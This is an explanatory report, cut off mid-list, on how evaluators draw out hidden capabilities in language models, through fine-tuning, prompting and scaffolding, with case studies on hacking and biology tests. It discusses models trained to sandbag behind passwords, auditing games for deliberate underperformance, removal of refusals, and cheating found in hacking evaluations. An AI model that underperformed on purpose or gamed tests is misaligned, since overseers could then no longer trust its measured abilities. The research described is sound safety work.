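Suppose two models both start by guessing at random among four options, a loss of 2 bits, and both end with a loss of 0.5 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 71%. The first model gets there after one example, so its EDL is 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess loss of 0.75 bits per example, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The second model had to absorb 500 times as much information to reach the same loss.

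One example can have a large effect because it may show the model which task to perform, out of several it can already do. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants. Teaching a new skill usually takes more examples, because together they must cover the whole skill. If a skill consists of 50 separate rules and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average for every rule to appear.

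Donoway and colleagues work mainly with simplified mathematical models. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks. It reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer, to keep the format from distorting the result.

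### Models that hide a known ability

A more direct check is to start with a model whose hidden ability is already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. Because the score with the password shows what the model can do, the researchers could measure how close they came to restoring that score without the password.

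Greenblatt and colleagues tested four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On the first three, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, it took a few hundred. They suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a one-letter answer does, and is harder to simply memorise.

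The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often well below their own scores with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The locked models never fully recovered their ability to explain errors in code, even with good reference answers, probably because the model had originally learned the task by reinforcement learning and did it better than the references.

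Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one group of MMLU subjects usually unlocked the rest, even when each group had its own password. But training on demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did not help much.

Reinforcement learning worked without demonstrations, though less reliably. In one version, the researchers had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that its answers rarely included a correct solution to reinforce.

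*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows the same dependence on the starting point in ordinary open models. Versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning under poor conditions such as scarce data or unreliable rewards, learned substantially only if they had first had supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough. The best results came from also giving the model more pre-training in the subject, which seems closer to teaching it new abilities than to bringing out ones it already had.

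Password-locked models may make fine-tuning look more powerful than it is. A simple rule about a password is probably easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in a normal model. Greenblatt and colleagues had also recently trained most of these models to do the tasks well. To test how much this mattered, they trained very small models on a toy task and locked some of them from the start of training instead of after it. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

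### When the other side tries to win

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) addressed the same problem by comparing prompting, fine-tuning and steering, a method that alters a model's internal signals while it runs. Later that year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used two opposing teams. One team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the second team, which had to find the two underperforming models.

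In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly labelled all three honest ones as underperforming. In the second phase, they could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, and they classified two of the five correctly.

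Despite that poor result, training on one correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The investigators still struggled because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This hardly matters to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because the honest models also had an elicitation gap, which the training reduced.

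Training on demonstrations from tests where the models were not underperforming did not restore their lost performance, and neither did training them not to refuse. This fits the earlier finding about subjects that had never been locked. A tester who fine-tunes a model on general science and then measures its biology score could miss an ability that one biology example would have revealed.

Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models across a practice game and the final game, and both underperforming models in the final game came from the same Llama model. They also warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

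### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, far more than most fine-tuning costs. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version that no longer refused requests, one specialised in biology and one in hacking.

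| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests, mostly from ending refusals and from web browsing | A slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point higher on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest; about equal on average across four outside tests | Equal or lower on every test |
| Compared with other open models | Usually the highest; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing on the outside tests | Not tested |

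The model learned less than the biology gains suggest. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%, but a version trained only to stop refusing would also have scored well above zero. The trained model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness.

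Hacking scores were harder to raise. The original model never refused these exercises, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so further training on hacking had little left to bring out. Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model added nothing, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than 4 points. On a set of simulated networks, every version scored 0% without hints.

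OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, but it also consulted outside reviewers, including METR. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the "High" level of risk in its safety framework.

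The comparison with other open models is less fair than the one with o3. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models and gave most of them no web browser, so they could probably do better than the results suggest. gpt-oss might also do better, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple scaffolds. They note that more elaborate scaffolds have helped in other hacking studies.

### Willingness and knowledge

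Removing a model's refusals can raise its measured ability without changing what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. A model that gets 70% of the questions right but answers only 5% of the requests scores 3.5%. If removing its safeguards raises the share it answers to 95%, and its accuracy stays the same, it scores 66.5%.

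Dombrowski and colleagues measured this difference in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. It grew with model size, because larger models know more and so their safeguards hold back more. The product is only a rough indicator, since choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test is much easier than giving someone instructions that work.

A gain from training a model to stop refusing matters as much to a safety evaluator as any other gain, because a malicious user would want it too. But it can't be used to estimate how much fine-tuning could raise the same model's score in mathematics or programming, where the model rarely refuses.

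### A large gain for under $36

A few months before the gpt-oss study, a Princeton-led team found much larger gains on an easier hacking test (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*). They tested an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 36 exercises from InterCode CTF, a public benchmark built from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them on its first attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, the team improved on this by more than 40%, which would take the score above 80%. The computing cost less than $36, and the model had no help from people or stronger models.

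Most of this improvement did not come from fine-tuning. In the best method, the model's weights stayed the same, and after each failure the model wrote itself advice for the next attempt. This worked better than simply trying again, even though the budget allowed up to 33 plain retries and only up to 15 rounds with advice. Both methods also had an advantage over the 58% baseline, because an exercise counted as solved if any of their attempts succeeded. That scoring is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying on a private copy of the target, but not when a failed attempt locks the account or raises an alarm.

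Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model for five epochs on records of its successful attempts at 33 exercises from a separate practice set. The whole process took 7.1 of the eight hours, or about $32 at the same price. The fine-tuned model did better than the original on the test exercises, whether it had one attempt or several. At this budget, though, a better prompt helped more than fine-tuning.

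The difference from OpenAI's result probably has several causes. The Qwen model was not a reasoning model and started out weaker as an agent, the exercises were easier, and each of the 36 exercises was worth almost 3 points. OpenAI's model had also already received the kind of training that Wei and colleagues added.

### What fine-tuning can cost

Fine-tuning for too long can hurt results when someone plans to take the best of many answers. When Wei and colleagues trained for ten epochs instead of five, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice exercises, but its answers became more alike. With many attempts allowed, it solved fewer exercises than the five-epoch version.

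Narrow training can also damage other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a model answered ordinary questions worse after being fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests than after a method that needed no training examples. The damage may show up only when the setup changes, as with the models mentioned earlier that did worse outside the scaffold they were fine-tuned in. OpenAI avoided most of this damage with gpt-oss, and the version that no longer refused kept its score on GPQA, the science test.

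Training a model to copy people can also limit its performance. For example, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. A model trained on records of the experts' work might lose that habit and do worse. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own approach, provided it succeeds often enough to learn.

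### Closed, open and stolen weights

Outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model unless its developer offers this as a service, so most independent tests rely on prompts, tools and scaffolds. The first phase of the auditing game shows how much such tests can miss when a model is deliberately underperforming. These tests probably miss less with an ordinary closed model, because its developer has a strong commercial reason to train it to perform well. On tasks the developer has trained the model to refuse, however, an outsider's low score may reflect only the refusals, so a result from the developer's own version without refusals is far more informative.

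A developer that keeps its weights secure can also repeat its tests as fine-tuning methods improve, and restrict access if the results get worse. It can no longer restrict access once it has published the weights. Redwood Research points out that no team of testers can match the combined efforts of everyone who might work on an open model over the following years. A test before release can at best show what a capable group could do with the methods available then.

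A thief can fine-tune stolen weights just as freely, including with methods published later. The developer can keep testing its own copy with those methods to learn what the thief might now be able to do, but it can no longer withdraw the model.

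## When do prompting and scaffolding add little?

Many prompts and scaffolds add little. Developers may have already trained the technique into the model, the model may lack a fact it needs or a way to check its work, or the technique's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. For example, "Think step by step" was once one of the most useful things to add to a prompt, but OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its o-series reasoning models, advises users to leave it out because it is unnecessary and can make results worse.

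When a technique adds little, the reason matters for estimating the elicitation gap. If training has already captured the technique's benefit, the model's score without the technique includes it. If the technique adds little because the model lacks a fact, a search tool may still help a lot.

### When training has already captured the gain

METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 is a clear case. OpenAI's further training added 25 points to the raw model's score, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements then added 8 points, in three steps:

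1. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in system for requesting tools.
2. It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and viewing images, and adjusted the prompts.
3. It added the verifier that picks one of eight actions, which roughly doubled the number of tokens per step.

The scores before and after these steps each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain is roughly between zero and 16 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The result is good evidence against a second jump of 25 points, but it does not show that METR's work on the scaffold was useless.

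METR says its estimates could be too high because it chose tasks of a difficulty that would reveal differences between these agents. It also kept some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group. Tasks with a more even spread of difficulty would probably have shown smaller gains.

The estimates could also be too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on work similar to METR's tasks, so enhancements might help more on dangerous tasks that are less like that training. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not train the agent on human demonstrations. Question answering, estimation and similar puzzles made up 61% of the test by weight, and a scaffold can help less with these than with a long software project.

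Several generations of models have absorbed chain-of-thought prompting in the same way. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared it with prompts that asked for an immediate answer and found gains of up to 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4, built on this technique. It finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. It then takes a majority vote over several answers, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 81% with five examples in the prompt and 90% with Medprompt.

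OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, made most of these techniques unnecessary. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that it scored 96% on MedQA with a plain prompt and beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of the nine tests in their main comparison. Adding worked examples lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA and had no effect or did harm on most other tests. Voting among several answers still helped on every test, probably because it adds more answers instead of more instructions. But five votes per question cost about $500 for the whole of MedQA, while GPT-4o with Medprompt reached about 92% for $50.

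Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a larger controlled comparison, testing eight prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions with eight models they did not ask to reason and four open reasoning models.

| Prompt | Average score, no reasoning requested | Average score, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| Think step by step | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| Think step by step, as an expert | 52.5% | 70.3% |
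| Think step by step, using inductive reasoning | 52.2% | 70.7% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Invent similar questions first | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| Repeat the question | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| Write a background document first | 47.2% | 67.9% |

The columns cover different models, so only comparisons within a column are fair. For models without reasoning, every prompt that asked for any kind of reasoning added 4 to 5 points, and the differences between those prompts were small enough to be due to chance. For reasoning models, no prompt helped, and writing a background document first lowered the score by 3 points.

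Turning on GPT-5.4's own reasoning raised its score from 61.2% to 73.9%, a larger gain than any of these prompts produced. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points from the same change.

Repeating the question did not help in either group, although Leviathan and colleagues had found that it often improved accuracy when reasoning was off. The two studies used different models and tests, so the benefit may not hold widely. Preet and colleagues did not adapt prompts to particular models, and they tested closed reasoning models such as GPT-5 only with the plain question. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about carefully tuned prompts or the strongest current models.

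### When the model lacks a fact or a way to check

Even before reasoning models, prompting a model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) added little on some tasks. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of scores with and without these prompts from 110 papers. The prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

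Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. Writing out the steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and a model that passed its equations to a separate solver did better still. Reasoning for longer doesn't usually seem to help these models recall a fact they can't otherwise remember, such as which river flows through a city.

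Expert personas are similarly limited, since telling a model that it is a doctor gives it no new medical knowledge. In the *ReasonLab* experiment, adding an expert role to the step-by-step prompt changed the average by less than half a point. But this was not a thorough test of personas, because the role was a reliability engineer, which suited the questions about industrial sensors much better than those about medicine.

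A programming experiment gave similar results. Khojah and colleagues told models to act as a software developer who follows best practices. This had no significant effect on whether the code worked, but it made the code more like what people write, according to *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026).

A persona can matter more when style is part of the score. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had models write one-sentence comments for existing code, and a GPT model graded the comments from 1 to 5. An expert persona raised GPT-4o's average score for Python from 3.71 to 4.26 but lowered the average for o1-mini, a reasoning model, from 4.12 to 4.04.

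In the same study, the AgentCoder scaffold helped only when it had feedback from running the code. AgentCoder uses separate agents to write code, write tests and run them, then returns any errors for repair. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% with a plain prompt to 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues removed the test results and repair rounds but kept the rest of AgentCoder, the score fell to 87.8%, lower than with the plain prompt.

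Scaffolding can lower a model's score when it gives the model wrong feedback. UniTrans, a scaffold for translating programs between languages, has the model write its own tests. When o1-mini translated Python into Java, it scored 68% with UniTrans and 80% with a simple prompt containing one example. Some of the tests were wrong, and o1-mini reasoned from them. Another scaffold, which used the benchmark's own tests, scored slightly above the simple prompt, but a real user wouldn't have those tests.

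Many tasks offer no reliable way to check an answer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to criticise and improve their own code comments, GPT-4o's grades rose, but o1-mini's fell from 4.23 to 3.76 for Java. Some scaffolds need feedback to run. METR left out LATS and a similar design in 2024 because both assume that the agent can submit several answers and learn how each one did, which METR's tasks did not allow. The lack of a reliable check may also explain the HealthBench plateau.

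### When coordination costs more than it brings

A more elaborate scaffold gives an agent more instructions to follow and more ways to fail. METR's basic scaffold had only a short prompt and two tools, a command line and Python. The two open-source scaffolds that did worse with the same model were AutoGPT, an agent program from 2023, and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit. The LangChain agent did very badly until METR replaced the parts that handled long outputs and commands that ran too long. Even then, it did worse than the basic scaffold.

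Dividing a task among several agents loses information, because each agent sees only part of the work and has to summarise what it knows in messages that leave things out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, including teams whose agents worked separately, teams whose agents debated, and teams with a coordinator who assigned the work. It kept the tools and prompts the same and limited the total number of steps.

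| Test | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams of agents helped most in financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another looked at the news. They did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two agents' work was unnecessary because the recipe took a single quick lookup and every agent could already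 see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores about 45%. This threshold is unreliable because it is a ratio of two numbers in a statistical model, and the numerator is not distinguishable from zero. The best teams also added only 3 points on web research and 1 point on command-line tasks, even though single agents scored well below 45% on both.

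Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks with a simulated customer. Their team had a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser that interpreted company policy. It scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent (uncertainty range 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

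Part of this loss came from flaws in the team. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run the full test on it. The 28-point loss therefore applies to this particular team, and a better one might lose less. The main reason for having a second agent check the policy was to reduce mistaken changes to the database, but the team did not reduce them.

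Having a single model play several roles can still help, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. But Starace found that on the harder questions, this approach beat ReAct only with the Claude models, not with Gemini or GPT-5.5.

### When the scaffold changes the question

Scaffolds seem to have small effects on safety tests too, at least on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the combined score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

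A third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so most copies answered an open question instead of the one on the test.

The format of a question has a large effect by itself. Removing the answer options raised scores by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the sycophancy test, and lowered them by 9.2 on MMLU. Part of this difference comes from grading, since a model has to judge the open answers. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the format fixed and used a scaffold that gave every copy the whole question. This scaffold made almost no difference. Of 1,100 open answers, 837 passed with it and 843 without it. For multiple-choice answers, the number that passed was 772 both with and without it.

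A scaffold with a small average effect can still change individual models' scores substantially. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better.

Format requirements can also distort capability scores. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required answers in a strict machine-readable format. At the hardest level, asking models to reason first made 11 of 13 less likely to answer in a valid format. Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70% to 7%. Those models may have reasoned no worse than before, but more of their answers could not be parsed.

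A similar error nearly occurred in the *ReasonLab* experiment. One prompt had models invent similar questions before answering, which led them to write several answers in one reply. Scoring the first answer instead of the last would have changed that prompt's score by more than 30 points, far more than the true effect of any prompt in the study.

### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

The results for step-by-step prompts and Medprompt suggest that prompting and scaffolding add less to newer models. METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex in 2026, which is consistent with this. Rudyk and colleagues tested the idea directly by comparing older and newer models from three families on 218 Python functions. GPT-4o gained less from structured prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo had, and some prompts made it worse. But Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from worked examples, including examples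 of mistakes to avoid. The Mistral results were mixed, and they are weak evidence about progress over time because they compared a small model with a much larger one.

Other findings from 2026 are stronger evidence against the idea that the gaps are shrinking. They include Starace's results on GAIA and some of AISI's tests, in which newer models gained more from large token budgets. On one level of the spatial reasoning test, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43%, the largest gain of any model, but lowered the score of the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 points.

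Two statistical effects can also make gaps between models appear to shrink when they don't. One is the ceiling on scores, since a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. The other is chance. Suppose two models would both average 50%, with or without a scaffold. In a single test without the scaffold, one might score 55% by luck and the other 45%. If both then score 50% with the scaffold, the "stronger" model seems to lose 5 points and the "weaker" one seems to gain 5.

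Yang and Shi avoided the second problem by measuring each model's ability and its gain on separate sets of tasks. They estimated that stronger models gain less, but the estimate was too uncertain to be conclusive.

The evidence suggests that a particular prompting or scaffolding technique adds less once developers train models to do the same thing unprompted. The total gain from prompting and scaffolding need not shrink, because stronger models can attempt longer tasks, where memory, tools and token budgets matter more. GPT-6 Astra did not need to be told to think step by step, but a scaffold that preserved its memory still raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 35 points.

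### Signs that a task has little headroom

The simplest sign that prompting and scaffolding will add little is a high score without them, and the highest achievable score is often below 100%. Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview's 96% on MedQA was already close to the limit set by mislabelled and ambiguous questions. Another sign is that two well-built but very different scaffolds give nearly the same score on a few hundred tasks. A third is that repeated attempts keep failing on the same tasks, so pass@5 is hardly higher than the score for one attempt.

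The most informative method is to read the failures. For example, if an agent solves 150 of 200 tasks, a tester could run it five times on each of the other 50 and sort the failures by cause.

| What went wrong | Tasks | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer format, or a tool broke | 4 | A better prompt or scaffold |
| The agent succeeded in some of the five runs | 10 | More attempts and a reliable check |
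| The agent lacked a fact | 6 | Web search |
| The agent made the same reasoning error every time | 26 | Probably a stronger model |
| The question or its official answer was wrong | 4 | Nothing |

Fixing the prompt and scaffold would let the model solve at most 4 more tasks, which is 2 points. More attempts could add up to 5 points and search up to 3. Together, these changes could raise the score by up to 10 points, to 85%. If the task offers no way to check an answer, most of the 5-point gain from more attempts would be lost.

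This estimate can be too low. Five identical failures don't prove that a model can't solve a task. Greenblatt showed that a round of repairs could solve ARC puzzles that thousands of fresh attempts by GPT-4o had missed. A model that hides an ability may also fail the same way every time until someone fine-tunes it. A tester who needs to rule out a dangerous capability should try at least one method that gives the model new feedback, and fine-tuning if possible, before concluding that the model can't fix the 26 repeated errors.

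## Have outsiders got more from a model than its developer reported?

Outsiders have sometimes got far more from a model than earlier published scores suggested, mostly on hacking tests. But few of the best-known cases compare an outsider's score with the developer's own score for the same model on the same test. Outsiders have also measured scores well below the developer's, as Epoch AI did when it tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath.

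### Plain agents on a hacking benchmark

In late 2024, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested AI agents on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school hacking exercises that Wei and colleagues later used. An agent solves an exercise by finding a hidden code called a flag. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that their agents solved 95% of the exercises that still worked.

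| Who ran the test | Model | Setup | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's creators | GPT-4 | Original scaffold | 40 of 100 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | DeepMind's own test | 24 of 81 (30%) |
| EnIGMA's developers | Not stated | Scaffold with interactive hacking tools | 72 of 100 |
| Palisade | GPT-4o | Original scaffold, one attempt | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Palisade | GPT-4o | Original scaffold, ten attempts | 43 of 85 (51%) |
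| Palisade | GPT-4o | Palisade's scaffold, five attempts | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Palisade | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Palisade's scaffold, five attempts | 81 of 85 (95%) |

In this table, only Google DeepMind was testing its own model, and Palisade did not run Gemini, so the jump from 30% to 95% reflects different models as well as a better setup. The three GPT-4o rows are a fairer comparison. Allowing ten attempts added 20 points in the original scaffold, and Palisade's scaffold added at least another 42, since Palisade used only five attempts.

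The original scaffold had held the model back. It stopped after ten actions and showed GPT-4o only its last five steps, with each result cut to 500 characters. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Palisade allowed 30 turns, kept the whole history, installed common hacking tools and had the model reason before each action. Undoing any one of the changes to the setup reduced the number of exercises solved by only two to eight, so no single change explains the result.

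Some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks on the same exercises it used for the final score. Agents sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other exercises, so the models had probably seen part of the benchmark in training. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those exercises were probably easy. GPT-4o had the same training in both scaffolds, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the 62-point rise. EnIGMA was closer to Palisade's result than the table suggests. Palisade left out 15 exercises, most of which needed websites that were no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes amount to 85% of the remaining exercises.

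In an earlier case, Meta reported success rates on its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark of 5% for one type of memory attack and 24% for another. Google's Project Zero security team raised these to 100% and 76% by changing the agent, according to Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Project Zero also relied on repeated attempts. Petrov and Volkov don't say which models produced the scores, and they attribute InterCode-CTF's original 40% to GPT-4o when it was GPT-4's score.

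### Open competitions

A single team can miss an approach that another would find. Palisade therefore invited AI developers to enter two hacking competitions in March 2025, with $7,500 in prizes. AISI had similarly offered a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds in November 2024.

The first competition had 20 challenges. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its older agent would solve about half, but that agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17 hours, and a third was Claude Code with a prompt written for hacking challenges. The extra work made no difference to the score, but the test was too easy to show whether it had produced a better agent.

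The second competition was much harder and had 62 challenges. The best AI entry solved 20 of them, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's scaffold could not do properly. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported a best score of 8% instead of 32%. Petrov and Volkov don't list the model behind every entry, so part of this gap may come from differences between the models.

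### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

XBOW sells an automated system that looks for security holes in websites. In August 2025, the company announced that its system had brought out hacking abilities in GPT-5 that OpenAI's tests had missed (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). This is a vendor's claim about its own product.

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reported little progress in hacking. On more than 100 public hacking exercises, GPT-5 did about as well as o3. It was given 16 attempts at each exercise and scored by pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. On five simulated networks, it solved none without hints in 30 attempts each.

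XBOW reports that its agent's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when it replaced a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models with GPT-5. The agent also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. Because the 24-point gain comes from changing models within the same product, it doesn't measure how much XBOW adds to GPT-5. That would require a score for GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on the same benchmark, which the company doesn't give.

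The two sets of results are compatible, since GPT-5 could be level with o3 and still beat the Sonnet and Gemini combination. De Moor and Ziegler add that o3 had not worked well in their product, though they give no score for it. If they are right, XBOW found a difference between o3 and GPT-5 that did not appear in OpenAI's exercises.

The system card contains better evidence that OpenAI's tests understated GPT-5. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, gave the model up to 50 turns on each of 36 challenges. It solved 25, including several that o3 had failed. On OpenAI's simulated networks, the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than the full model, which OpenAI says is probably because the full model typically worked for less time. A longer run might therefore have raised its score, and OpenAI says these results are probably lower bounds.

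### Government tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

AISI's simulated networks are its own, so there are no developer scores to compare with its results, but the results can still test a developer's general claims. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports that claim. Mythos completed the 32-step company attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens.

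Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later reported three of ten, but we can conclude almost nothing from a difference of one success in ten attempts.

The early comparison was also unfair to Mythos because AISI had first tested an earlier version. The six out of ten that AISI reported in May came from a newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that the earlier version scored very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An outside score was too low here because the developer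 had kept improving the model, which is a different problem from poor elicitation.

AISI's standard setup also deliberately limits models to a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. AISI says this understates what models can do, as its experiments with larger token budgets showed. High scores need checking too, because in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

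### When outsiders score lower

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, later tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that two smaller OpenAI models scored higher than o3 in Epoch AI's test.

At least three things may have differed:

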